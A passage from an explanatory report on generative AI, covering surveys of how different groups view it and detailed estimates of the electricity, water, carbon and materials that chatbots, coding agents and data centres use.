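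- **Friction:** the teacher makes the cost visible, for instance by having students count their images or by buying credit in small amounts.
- **Refusal:** the teacher decides that the environmental cost outweighs the educational benefit and explains this to the class.

Lupetti and colleagues separate refusal on environmental grounds from refusal over plagiarism or lost skills, although they accept that the reasons often overlap. An educator can combine several of the middle positions. The list comes from three people's reflections on their own teaching, so it isn't evidence of how many educators hold each view. It does include options between unlimited use and none for people who worry about the environmental impact.

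### Software developers

Surveys of software developers show heavy use and mostly practical worries. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) cites a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, in which 84% of respondents used or planned to use AI tools and 51% of professional developers used them daily. *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026) compares those results with a survey of German developers. In both surveys, the biggest problem with AI agents was "hallucinations", meaning false or invented output. Stack Overflow's respondents also had strong concerns about security and privacy, while the Germans were split between those who were very concerned and those who weren't, with few in between.

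Among developers, the use of other people's code stands out as a social cost. In *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025), open-source developers, who publish their code for others to reuse under set conditions, worried mainly about companies' use of unlicensed training data and the legal status of AI-generated code. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) summarises a survey of 574 developers in which opinion on the legal questions varied widely.

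Studies on ethics can struggle to find participants. *What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?* (2025) received only 32 usable survey responses, even after emailing 831 authors of relevant papers, advertising on social media and contacting colleagues. People who answer such a survey probably care more about the subject than most developers do.

### Why the groups differ

All of these groups consist of people who chose to respond, including Pew's experts. The table compares what they put first.

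| Group | Main concerns | How researchers found them |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts (McClain and colleagues) | Inaccurate information, from a list of seven | Emails to conference authors and presenters |
| Game industry (GDC) | Data sourcing, energy use and job loss | Partly community outreach |
| Scientists who don't use AI to program (O'Brien and colleagues) | Ethics and learning to program | Mailing lists and online communities |
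| School teachers (Dangol and colleagues) | Loss of professional judgement, accuracy and stigma | Volunteers from one district, chosen for variety |
| University instructors (Lyu and colleagues) | Cheating and weaker learning | Invitations to all teaching staff at one university |
| Software developers (*Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry*) | False output | Separate surveys by Stack Overflow and German researchers |

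Some of the differences arise because the groups were asked different questions. The experts chose from a list that didn't include the environment, while the scientists had to explain why they avoided a tool. Translators, librarians and health workers have different jobs and risks, so none of these results can represent their views.

People may be more critical when AI could replace them, which could explain the remaining differences. The game survey partly supports this, since artists, designers and programmers are more negative than executives, who may save money if AI does some of the work. Investors and company leaders are also more positive than the public. In Just Capital's *Wave 2 AI Report* (2026), 94% of investors and 90% of corporate leaders expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years, compared with 66% of the public. The public figure is much higher than Pew's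 17%, probably because Just Capital asked people to choose between net positive and net negative. A later Just Capital report (2026) found that people broadly accept the promise of AI but worry about who will share in the gains.

The risk of replacement doesn't fully explain professionals' views, however. Half of Pew's experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for software engineers, as did 48% of the public, yet 76% of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally. Many developers outside the game industry also use AI daily, although it can now write much of their code. Game workers may be more hostile because their industry was already losing jobs. In GDC's survey, 28% of respondents had lost a job in the previous two years. Only 6% of those who had seen layoffs said that their employer gave automation or AI as a reason, though employers may not always be open about this.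 Fear of replacement explains environmental objections even less well. O'Brien and colleagues found the environment, but not replacement, among the reasons in the scientists' answers.

Technical knowledge is another possible explanation, but the evidence is inconsistent. GDC suggests that the more game workers know about generative AI, the less they like it, but its survey didn't test their knowledge, and the business staff who use the tools most are among the least critical. By contrast, Lyu and colleagues found that instructors with more distrust tended to be slightly less familiar with generative AI. The most distrustful group rated its familiarity at 3.86 on a five-point scale, compared with an average of 3.96 overall. Among the scientists, computing researchers used AI for programming more than those in other fields, but people with more years of programming experience used it slightly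 less.

People who can program or train a model don't necessarily know how much electricity or water a data centre uses, and Pew didn't test its experts on that. The experts' disagreement over the environment suggests that technical expertise alone doesn't settle the question. The men and women in Pew's survey may work in different branches of the field, since the conferences covered ethics and policy as well as engineering, and they may weigh the same harm differently.

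## How much energy does one request use, and how is that measured?

A short text answer from a major chatbot uses roughly 0.2 to 0.6 Wh, according to the best recent figures. A 10-watt bulb uses that much in one to four minutes. A long reasoning answer uses about ten times as much energy as a short one. A task given to a coding agent may use several hundred times as much, though that estimate is far less certain. Researchers get these figures by metering a company's own service, running openly available models on known hardware, or calculating from a server's power and speed.

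### Metering inside a company's own service

Google used the first method for its Gemini assistant. Elsworth and colleagues identified every model that serves Gemini, including small ones that sort and rank requests, and traced the machines each model ran on. They took power readings from the machines' power supplies, tracked how long each machine spent working and waiting, and added the site's overhead before dividing each model's total by its number of prompts. For the median text prompt in May 2025, the result was 0.24 Wh:

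- 0.14 Wh for the accelerators while they worked
- 0.06 Wh for the host computers
- 0.02 Wh for idle machines
- 0.02 Wh for the site's overhead

This system boundary leaves out training, data storage, outside networks and the user's own device. Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh by counting only the accelerators, and only in the 10% of data centres that used the least energy per prompt. Their broader count gave a figure 2.4 times as high for the same product in the same month.

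Metering captures real traffic and idle time, but only the operator can do it. Google executives Vahdat and Dean (2025) state in a footnote to *How much energy does Google's AI use?* that no independent third party has verified the data.

### Running open models on known hardware

Outsiders can measure the energy use of an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its parameters, by running it on their own chips. The AI Energy Score, a rating scheme run by the AI company Hugging Face and the software company Salesforce, does this with set tasks on Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Testers send the model one request at a time and measure only the energy the GPUs use. This makes it easy to compare models, but a busy chatbot service handles many requests at once. Another benchmark, ML.ENERGY, imitates those conditions.

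Elsworth and colleagues compared two benchmark results for the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The AI Energy Score result was about 1.7 Wh per prompt, six times the other result of about 0.28 Wh. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) explains that energy per token depends on the hardware, the serving software and the workload as well as the model.

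The most popular chatbots run on closed models, which outsiders can't download, so a benchmark can only test models that may resemble them.

### Calculating from server power and speed

The third method needs no meter. It uses this formula:

energy per answer (Wh) = server power (W) × PUE × tokens in the answer ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600)

If a hypothetical server draws 10 kW in a data centre with a PUE of 1.2, the site uses 12,000 joules a second to run it. If the server produces 5,000 tokens a second, each token takes 2.4 joules. A watt-hour is 3,600 joules, so each token takes about 0.00067 Wh, and a 500-token answer takes about 0.33 Wh.

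The 5,000 tokens a second is the server's combined output, for example for 100 people who each receive 50 tokens a second. If only ten people use the server, each at the same speed, output falls to 500 tokens a second, but power falls much less. If the server still draws 6 kW, a 500-token answer uses 2 Wh, six times as much as before, although the user sees no difference. Sharing a server saves energy because the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory to produce each token, and one fetch can serve many people.

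*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports measurements of this effect on two types of Nvidia GPU. With 10-token answers, processing 16 requests together cut the energy per token by a factor of 6.3 when the input was about 500 tokens long, but by a factor of only 1.17 when it was about 4,000, probably because reading a long input already keeps the chips busy. Per-token figures can be misleading. In the same tests, when a small Llama model wrote 512 tokens per answer instead of 10, energy per token fell by 90% but total energy rose fivefold.

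The most thorough calculation of this kind comes from Microsoft. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) used a range of plausible values for each part of the formula. They assumed servers with eight or ten H100 GPUs, running on average at about 70% of maximum power, and took the speeds from Nvidia's published benchmarks. They then simulated 10,000 requests for each model, with a median answer of 300 tokens. For three open models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median was 0.31 Wh per request, and the middle half of the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. The version published in the journal *Joule* in 2026 has the same figures.

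The researchers, who all work for Microsoft, conclude that estimates that ignore server sharing, including the AI Energy Score, overstate the energy use of large services by a factor of 4 to 20. Microsoft has an interest in low figures, and the researchers assume that servers are almost fully busy. Their results aren't unusually low, however. They calculated 0.39 Wh per request for the largest Llama 3.1 model, while ML.ENERGY measured 0.21 Wh for the GPUs alone.

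### How the main figures compare

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours" (quoted in Willison, 2025), but OpenAI has not said how it arrived at the figure. Altman didn't explain which models or equipment it covered, how long the queries were, or whether "average" meant the mean or the median.

The French developer Mistral AI published a life-cycle study, which covers a product's impact from manufacture to use. It reports the emissions and water use for a 400-token answer but not the energy use, as Bahi (2026) points out in *TokWatt*. Outsiders can't calculate the energy from the emissions without knowing how carbon-intensive the electricity was and how much of the total came from making the hardware.

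| Source | Energy per request | What it describes | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Elsworth and colleagues) | 0.24 Wh | Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | Accelerators, host computers, idle machines, site overhead |
| OpenAI (Willison) | 0.34 Wh | "Average" ChatGPT query, June 2025 | Not stated |
| Microsoft (Oviedo and colleagues) | 0.31 Wh | Median simulated answer from three large open models | Busy servers and site overhead |
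| Epoch AI (Ostrovsky) | About 0.6 Wh | 100-word message to a free chatbot, July 2026 | Answering, plus a share of the model's development |
| AI Energy Score (Oviedo and colleagues) | 1.7 Wh | Llama 3.1 70B, one request at a time | GPUs only |
| Mistral AI (Bahi) | Not published | Life-cycle study of its model Mistral Large 2 | Emissions and water |

Epoch AI's figure is higher at least partly because it includes the energy used to develop the model. Each request's share of that energy depends on how many requests the model will answer before its developer retires it, a number no leading developer discloses. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), by the climate-software company Watershed, gives an example of a company's AI use in which training makes up between 32% and 56% of the emissions, depending on the number assumed. If energy divided in the same way, answering the message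 would take about 0.3 to 0.4 Wh of Epoch AI's 0.6 Wh, close to the other estimates.

Bahi's database contains 134 published estimates for all kinds of AI task. For a short chat answer, the estimates range from 0.03 to 3.3 Wh after Bahi adjusts them to a common boundary. The lowest is for a very small model, and the highest is an outdated 2023 estimate. But the five estimates for the default version of ChatGPT or Gemini, or for a typical large service, all lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Their agreement is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than five separate measurements would be, because only Google's figure comes from meters. Of the other four, one is a statement by Altman and three are calculations.

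The adjustment is imperfect. Bahi converts figures for accelerators alone by multiplying them by 1.72, a ratio taken from Google's data. Multiplying Google's own accelerator-only figure of 0.10 Wh by this ratio gives 0.17 Wh, well below the 0.24 Wh that Google measured, because the 0.10 Wh figure came from unusually efficient sites. Idle machines are an even bigger gap in the evidence, since Google's estimate is the only one in the database that counts them fully.

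### What a median hides

Google's "median" is one model's average energy per prompt, rather than the energy of the middle prompt. Elsworth and colleagues calculated this average for each model, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt.

Google's median can be far below the mean. Suppose, for example, that 60% of prompts go to a small model that averages 0.24 Wh, 30% to a larger one that averages 1 Wh, and 10% to a reasoning model that averages 10 Wh. Google's method would give 0.24 Wh, but the mean would be 1.44 Wh, six times as high. Google hasn't published the real mix, but Elsworth and colleagues acknowledge that small groups of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy, either because they involve many tokens or because they run on little-used machines. They chose the median because these outliers vary a lot over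 time and would distort a picture of typical use. That is a fair reason, but multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts won't give Gemini's total energy use.

The Microsoft results have a similar gap. Oviedo and colleagues report a median of 0.31 Wh per request, but they also estimate that a billion ordinary requests use 0.73 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 0.73 Wh each. Part of the difference comes from the 31% they add for uneven demand, spare machines and networking. Without that addition, the mean is still about 0.56 Wh, nearly twice the median, because a few long answers raise it.

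Google reports that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, which implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024. Elsworth and colleagues attribute most of the drop to better models. But with their method, moving most users to a smaller model would lower the median even if the most demanding requests used as much energy as before.

### Reasoning, images and video

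The type of task makes far more difference than the choice among the main chatbot estimates. These are Bahi's central estimates and ranges:

| Task | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting a text into a category | 0.0023 Wh | 0.0011–0.0034 Wh |
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 Wh |
| One image | 1.2 Wh | 0.63–13 Wh |
| Question about a long document | 2.9 Wh | 2.5–6.0 Wh |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 Wh |
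| One short video | 124 Wh | 4.3–944 Wh |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 Wh |

Many of these rest on thin evidence. For example, nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning figure come from a single modelling study.

Oviedo and colleagues estimated the energy used for reasoning separately. Assuming a median answer of 5,000 tokens, including the model's intermediate working, they calculated a median of 3.91 Wh, with an interquartile range of 2.15 to 7.05 Wh. This is the source of the often-quoted 3.9 Wh. The estimate combines three very different models, one of which, DeepSeek-R1, used 10.6 Wh. The estimate is probably too low for very long answers, because it assumes that servers maintain their speed, but in practice they slow down as the text grows.

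Long reasoning requests can use most of the energy even when they are a small share of all requests. At the median figures, 100 ordinary requests use 31 Wh. If ten of them become long reasoning requests, those ten use about 39 Wh and the other 90 use about 28 Wh. The total more than doubles, to 67 Wh, and the ten long requests account for 58% of it. The full simulation gives a similar result, with the energy for a billion requests rising from 0.73 to 1.7 GWh. Oviedo and colleagues assumed the 10% share, partly because long answers would then make up about half of all tokens, which fits public traffic data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

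UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026) reports United Nations University estimates that generating a typical image uses enough electricity to run a 10-watt bulb for 17 minutes, and a complex video enough to run it for 42 hours. These work out to about 2.8 Wh and 420 Wh, so one such video uses as much energy as about 150 images, or more than 1,200 short chat answers at 0.34 Wh each.

Both figures are well above Bahi's central estimates but within the ranges. The range for video is especially wide because the models differ. It runs from 4.3 Wh, used by a model with 13 billion parameters to make a clip on a single GPU, to 944 Wh, used by a newer version of CogVideoX. These are all open models working at modest resolutions, and no company has published measurements for its leading closed video model.

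### Coding agents

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model work through a software task by itself, reading files, writing code, running it and fixing errors. One instruction from the user can trigger dozens of calls to the model. Each call sends the model the whole conversation so far, including the files the agent has read. The service keeps an already processed copy of this text in a cache so the model doesn't have to process it all again, but the model still has to read the cached copy for every new token it writes. Engineers call this a cache read.

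*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of such work in 2026. It covers ten weeks of one engineer's work with Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, from June to August 2026. The 42 sessions contained 752 separate tasks and processed 0.99 billion tokens. Cache reads made up 94.8% of the tokens, and text that the model wrote only 0.4%. The token counts come from billing records, but Vartziotis and colleagues estimated the energy because nobody metered it.

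Vartziotis and colleagues estimated the energy use in two ways. EcoLogits, an open-source calculator, gave about 10 kWh for the whole ten weeks, or 2.6 Wh per call to the AI model. It bases the chips' energy use on output tokens alone, so it ignores nearly all the tokens. The researchers' own method, which also counts the energy of cache reads, gave about 250 kWh, with a range of 105 to 585 kWh, or about 65 Wh per call. They consider this estimate towards the high end of what is plausible, and it depends on a formula that its developers have tested only on short requests.

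Two other people have estimated the energy of their own Claude Code use. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) started from an Epoch AI estimate for a very long chatbot request and divided the energy between types of token according to Anthropic's prices. Output tokens cost five times as much as fresh input, and cache reads a tenth as much, so Couch assumed the same ratios for energy. Couch calls this "napkin math", since prices also reflect business strategy. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, Zeke Hausfather of the technology company Stripe applied three published methods to eight weeks of his token counts. The estimates ranged from about 70 to 330 kWh, with a best estimate of 170 kWh, or about 150 Wh for each instruction typed.

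| Source | Tokens per session | Energy per session | Energy per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couch | 0.6 million (median) | 41 Wh | About 70 Wh |
| The Climate Brink | About 10 million (median) | About 600 Wh | About 60 Wh |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, EcoLogits | 24 million (mean) | About 240 Wh | About 10 Wh |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, own model | 24 million (mean) | About 5,900 Wh | About 250 Wh |

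The first two sources' estimates of energy per session differ mainly because Hausfather's sessions were much longer. Their estimates per million tokens are similar, but they don't independently confirm each other, since both assume that a cache read uses a tenth of the energy of fresh input. Applying Couch's rates to the token counts from Vartziotis and colleagues gives about 67 kWh, which is between their two estimates. Anthropic doesn't publish the energy its models use per token, which could settle the matter.

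A small agent can use far less. *AgentStop* (2026) measured about 3 Wh per failed task for an open coding model on consumer hardware, even though a task could take 50 to 60 calls. *WFDB-x* (2026) describes a much larger, 15-day project in which one main Claude session and 166 helper sessions wrote a software package in seven programming languages. They made 18,655 calls and generated 10 million tokens. At Couch's rate, the output alone would take about 20 kWh, not counting the text the agents read.

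How people use an agent also affects how much energy it uses. Text from earlier tasks builds up during a session, so the agent keeps reprocessing text it may no longer need. Vartziotis and colleagues calculate that starting a new session for every task would have cut their estimate by up to 61%. The real saving would be smaller, because the agent would sometimes have to find the same information again. They also estimate that Anthropic's large Opus model needs about ten times as much energy as its small Haiku model for the same tokens, although a smaller model may need more attempts.

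### Why figures from 2025 may be out of date

The Google and OpenAI figures describe chatbots in mid-2025. Vahdat and Dean warn that Google's figure doesn't represent every Gemini text prompt or predict future performance. If efficiency has kept improving, the same short answer may now use less than 0.24 Wh. But companies have also introduced new models, and people now use AI for longer and more complex work. Hausfather thinks the 2025 chatbot figures are basically right but increasingly unrepresentative of how people use AI.

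In *Energy use of AI inference*, Mytton argues for measuring energy per completed task instead of per request. This would include failed attempts, searches and all the calls an agent makes to complete the task. It would also allow a fairer comparison between a large model that succeeds on the first attempt and a small one that needs several.

The energy used for short answers may be a poor guide to a person's total use. In an example from Bahi, someone uses about 176 Wh in a day by requesting 20 short answers, three reasoning answers, two images and one answer about a long document, and giving one task to a coding agent. The agent's task accounts for 85% of that energy, and the 20 short answers for 4%.

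## How large is the total use of electricity, water and materials?

The world's data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, or 1.5% to 2% of the global total. AI probably accounted for between a fifth and a third of that, but it is not known how much of AI's share was generative AI. Totals for water and materials are much less certain, because they depend heavily on what each estimate counts.

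### Electricity

The 485 TWh figure comes from the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while global electricity demand grew by 3%. In the agency's central projection, data centres will use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand.

Nobody meters all the world's data centres, and few companies report their use in detail. Even for Amazon, the IEA had to work out electricity use from figures on water. It therefore starts with the number of servers, storage drives and network devices that manufacturers ship, and estimates how many are in service. For servers, it uses this formula:

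average power = idle power + utilisation × (maximum power − idle power)

The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, of which 352 TWh went to computing equipment and 133 TWh to cooling, power conversion and other overhead. It calculates the servers' share from their power draw when idle and at full load and their average utilisation. For example, a hypothetical server that draws 2 kW when idle and 10 kW at full load would average 6 kW at 50% utilisation. The IEA then adds drives and network devices, and multiplies the result by a typical power usage effectiveness (the ratio of a site's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment) for each region and type of site. The total excludes mobile networks, users' own devices and the factories that make the equipment.

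Counting shipments also avoids relying on developers' plans, many of which will not be built. By January 2026, for example, large projects in Texas, mostly data centres, had asked to connect more than 230 GW, although the state's record peak demand is 85 GW. The IEA's scenarios for 2030 range from 833 TWh, if investment weakens and grid connections are slow, to 1,008 TWh, if AI spreads faster than expected. For 2035, they range from 942 to 1,637 TWh.

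Electricity use by AI-focused data centres, which have large numbers of accelerators, grew by 50% in 2025. The IEA expects it to more than triple to about 465 TWh by 2030. These figures imply that AI-focused sites used roughly 100 TWh in 2024 and 150 TWh in 2025. They therefore accounted for about 50 TWh of the 70 TWh increase in electricity use by all data centres in 2025.

The 150 TWh doesn't measure generative AI specifically, because accelerators also run recommendation systems and other kinds of AI, and some generative AI runs in ordinary data centres. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower figure of 93 TWh for all AI work in 2025, about a fifth of data-centre electricity. The two estimates use different definitions, and neither separates generative AI from other AI.

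### Carbon, water and land

Aczel and colleagues at the United Nations University's institute for water, environment and health argue that carbon alone is a poor guide to AI's environmental impact. They also estimate the water and land needed to generate its electricity. To do this, they multiply an electricity total by the world-average carbon, water and land footprints of a kilowatt-hour. Dividing their totals by the electricity total gives about 422 g of CO2e, 10 litres of water and 150 square centimetres of land (roughly the size of a postcard) per kWh.

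| All data centres, unless marked | IEA | UN University |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 2025 | 485 TWh | 448 TWh |
| AI only, 2025 | About 150 TWh (AI-focused sites) | 93 TWh (AI work) |
| Electricity, 2030 | About 950 TWh | 945 TWh |
| AI only, 2030 | About 465 TWh (AI-focused sites) | 378 TWh (AI work) |
| Emissions, 2025 | About 175 million tonnes (implied) | 189 million tonnes CO2e |
| Later emissions | About 350 million tonnes in 2035 | 399 million tonnes CO2e in 2030 |
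| Water, 2030 | No estimate | 9.3 trillion litres |
| Land, 2030 | No estimate | 14,500 square kilometres |

The two electricity figures for 2025 differ by 8%, which isn't surprising for estimates. The figures for 2030 are nearly the same, but their agreement isn't independent confirmation, because 945 TWh is also the exact figure in the IEA's central projection.

The emissions figures differ mainly because the sources make different assumptions about how clean electricity will be. The IEA expects data centres' emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, while their electricity use grows about 2.5-fold. Emissions per kWh would therefore fall from about 360 g to 290 g. Aczel and colleagues use 422 g per kWh for both 2025 and 2030. Their figure of 399 million tonnes is therefore best read as an estimate of what data centres would emit in 2030 if electricity were no cleaner than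 in 2025.

The IEA estimates that data centres will produce about 2% of the power sector's emissions in 2035. The world emits roughly 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from energy and industry. Data centres now produce about 0.5% of that total, and 350 million tonnes would be about 0.9%. If AI uses between a fifth and a third of data centres' electricity, it now produces about 0.1% to 0.15% of world emissions.

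World averages suit carbon footprints better than water footprints. American data centres use about 46% of the electricity in the IEA's total, and according to Aczel and colleagues, power generation in the United States needs at least 43% less water per kWh than the world average. Correcting for this alone would lower their water total by about a fifth, if other countries matched the average. For carbon, the national differences partly cancel. The US grid emits 18% less carbon per kWh than average, but China's, which supplies about a quarter of the electricity, emits 21% more.

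Aczel and colleagues' figure for AI's water use is 3.7 trillion litres. According to the university's press release, published by UNRIC, "AI's water use will match the needs of 1.3 billion people" by 2030, but this comparison is based on the 9.3 trillion litres for all data centres, including those used for film streaming and payroll. It also allows each person only about 20 litres a day, a bare minimum for domestic use.

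### What a chatbot uses, and what uses the rest

ChatGPT handles about 2.5 billion prompts a day, a figure that dates from mid-2025. At an average of 0.42 Wh each, as Aczel and colleagues assume, this comes to:

2.5 billion × 0.42 Wh × 365 days = 383 GWh a year

That is 0.383 TWh, or less than 0.1% of the electricity that data centres use. Long reasoning answers and agent tasks could make the true average much higher, but even at ten times the energy per prompt, the total would be about 3.8 TWh, still under 1%. The IEA similarly calculates that 10 billion requests a day, roughly the number of internet searches worldwide, would use about 3.6 TWh a year at a high estimate of 1 Wh each.

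Most of the remaining electricity isn't used for AI. According to the IEA, about 335 TWh went to data centres that don't focus on AI. These sites store files and run websites, online shops, video streaming, company software and some AI.

It is harder to explain what uses AI's own share, which Aczel and colleagues put at 93 TWh. They estimate that running finished models takes 80% to 90% of this, or 74 to 84 TWh, but ChatGPT's text prompts would account for only about 0.5% of that amount. Training would also explain only a small part of the total, since the best outside estimates for training GPT-4 are 50 to 70 GWh, and even a hundred such runs would use only about 6 TWh.

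The remainder must include images, video, coding agents, AI built into search engines and business software, recommendation systems, experiments and idle machines. The estimates of energy per prompt may also be too low, or the estimate of AI's share of data-centre electricity too high. The IEA notes that no company that publishes its energy use per prompt has said how it divides its computing capacity among these uses. Without that breakdown, a small figure per prompt can be consistent with a large total.

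### Counting water

A data centre uses water in two main ways. Some evaporates on site to carry heat away, and power stations also use water to generate the centre's electricity. Coal, gas and nuclear plants need water for cooling, hydropower reservoirs lose it through evaporation, and crops grown for fuel need it too.

The amount of water a power station withdraws can be very different from the amount it consumes. A plant that passes river water through its cooling system once and returns it may withdraw a huge volume but consume little. A plant with cooling towers withdraws far less but evaporates most of it. Withdrawal measures how much water must be available to the plant, while consumption measures how much other users lose.

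Vahdat and Dean estimate that Google's median Gemini text prompt consumes 0.26 mL of water, or about five drops. They multiplied the prompt's 0.24 Wh by the average water use of Google's data centres in 2024, about 1.1 litres per kWh. This covers only water used at the data centres. At the UN University's estimate of the world average, 10 litres per kWh, generating the electricity would take another 2.4 mL, for a total of about 2.7 mL, ten times Google's figure. With typical American electricity, the total would be about 1.1 to 1.6 mL.

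The larger water figures depend on how much of the evaporation from reservoirs is attributed to electricity. Brazil gets most of its electricity from hydropower, and its water footprint per kWh is nearly triple the world average. But a reservoir may also supply farms and cities or prevent floods, and there is no obviously correct way to divide the evaporation among these uses. Google's figure avoids this problem by leaving out power generation, which makes it more precise but far less complete.

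An average also doesn't show where and when the water is used. Google limits water cooling at some sites where supplies are under stress, so the same prompt may need almost no cooling water in one place and much more in another. The company aims to replenish 120% of the fresh water it consumes across its offices and data centres, but water restored to one river basin doesn't help people who depend on another.

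### Counting carbon

The main choice in counting a data centre's carbon emissions is between location-based and market-based accounting. Location-based accounting counts the electricity that reaches the site, using the average emissions of the local grid. Market-based accounting counts the electricity the operator pays for, including any contracts for clean power. Under the market-based method, an operator in a region that burns a lot of coal can report low emissions by buying the output of a distant wind farm, even though its site still runs on power from the local grid.

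Google's figure of 0.03 g of CO2e per prompt implies emissions of about 125 g per kWh of electricity. Vahdat and Dean say they used the average "grid carbon intensity" for the company's sites, but 125 g is only about a third of the US average, which is roughly 346 g according to the UN University's figures. The gap strongly suggests that they credited Google for clean power it has bought. At the US average, the prompt would emit about 0.08 g, and at the world average about 0.10 g.

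The choice also affects reported progress. Google says that its median prompt's carbon footprint fell 44-fold in a year. Most of that fall came from the 33-fold drop in energy use. The rest came from a drop of about a quarter in emissions per kWh, which Google attributes partly to its work on carbon-free energy.

Clean-power contracts add to the supply of clean power when they pay for wind farms or reactors that nobody would otherwise have built. Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to the IEA. The agency expects that by 2027 the renewable power that data centres contract for will equal half of the electricity that commercial sites use. But most operators match purchases to use over a year, so solar power bought at noon can offset electricity from gas at midnight. Google and Microsoft plan to match purchases to use every hour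 by 2030, which usually requires batteries or a steady source such as nuclear power.

The IEA expects fossil fuels to still generate about half of the electricity that data centres actually receive in 2030, with gas supplying about 30% and coal about 20%. It expects renewables to supply just over a third.

Lower-carbon electricity can require more water or land. Aczel and colleagues calculate that replacing coal with bioenergy cuts carbon by 72% on average, but multiplies the water footprint by more than 30 and the land footprint by 100. Wind and solar don't have the same water problem, so each replacement for coal should be assessed separately.

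### Chips and electronic waste

None of the totals above includes making the hardware. The IEA counts equipment only once it is running in a data centre, and the UN University's carbon, water and land figures cover only electricity. Chip factories use electricity, very pure water, and various chemicals and gases, some of which are strong greenhouse gases. As electricity gets cleaner, manufacturing will account for a larger share of the hardware's lifetime emissions.

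There is no reliable global total for the environmental impact of making AI hardware, but production is growing quickly. The IEA expects annual shipments of accelerators to grow 2.2 times between 2025 and 2030. Each accelerator also needs more memory. Leading systems had less than 150 gigabytes in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. The fast memory they use takes three times as much silicon wafer as ordinary memory for the same capacity. Manufacturing emissions could therefore grow faster than the number of chips, unless factories become cleaner.

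Supplies of some materials are vulnerable. Chip factories use helium to cool and clean their equipment, and have no substitute for it for the most advanced chips. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the 2026 conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants. China refines 99% of the world's gallium, a metal used in some of the components that control power in data centres. Batteries and servers also contain lithium, cobalt and rare earths, and Aczel and colleagues note that companies often mine such materials where environmental protection is weak.

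Aczel and colleagues give a figure of up to 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year from AI infrastructure by 2030. This is the upper end of a projection, and the actual amount will depend on how long operators keep their servers and how many they resell or recycle. Keeping a server longer reduces waste but delays the switch to more efficient chips, so the best time to replace it depends partly on how clean its electricity is. The weight of the waste is a poor measure of its harm, because even a small amount of lead, cadmium or mercury can contaminate soil and water if people dismantle equipment without proper protection.

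### Does greater efficiency reduce total use?

AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 even though, according to the IEA, energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Better chips account for only a small part of that fall, since their performance per watt improves by about 30% to 40% a year. Most of it comes from better software and from small models that can now match older, larger ones.

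Aczel and colleagues explain this with the rebound effect: efficiency makes AI cheaper, so people use more of it. The economist William Stanley Jevons described the extreme case in the 19th century, when more efficient use of coal in England led to higher coal consumption. The size of a rebound is:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

If energy per task falls tenfold, the expected saving is 90%. If people then run four times as many tasks, energy use falls by only 60%, and the rebound (the share of the expected saving lost to extra use) is 33%. If they run 15 times as many, energy use rises by 50% and the rebound is 156%. A rebound above 100% is called the Jevons paradox.

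Taken literally, the IEA's figures match the second case, but the tasks have changed. Major AI companies reported about three times as many active users over the year, not 15 times as many. Much of the remaining growth probably came from tasks that use more energy, such as reasoning, video and agents. A chat answer can use a tenth of the energy it did a year earlier even if the average request uses more.

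The figures also do not show that efficiency caused the growth. People may use AI more because it has become more capable, or because companies have added it to products they already use. To measure the rebound, researchers would need to know how much AI people would have used if its energy efficiency had not improved. Cheaper computing almost certainly accounts for some of the growth, since agents that make dozens of calls per task would otherwise be too expensive for most users.

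The supply of chips offers another explanation. While demand exceeds supply, companies keep nearly all the AI chips they can buy in use, so a more efficient model lets the same chips do more work instead of using less electricity. Total use depends mainly on how many chips factories can make and how many the grid can power. The IEA expects a memory shortage to limit chip production until at least late 2027.

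Efficiency still matters, because without it the same work would take far more electricity. In an IEA scenario with the same demand for AI but greater efficiency, data centres use 8% less electricity than in the central projection in 2030 (868 TWh) and 15% less in 2035. The scenario assumes that people don't respond to greater efficiency by using more AI, so the real saving could be smaller.

Aczel and colleagues want both better technology and limits on the length of answers and the resolution of images and video. Such limits could save a lot of energy on video, because the energy a typical model needs rises with the square of the number of frames. Halving the frames saves about 75%, and halving both the width and height of the picture saves about 94%, though both changes lower the quality somewhat.

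### Could AI save more energy than it uses?

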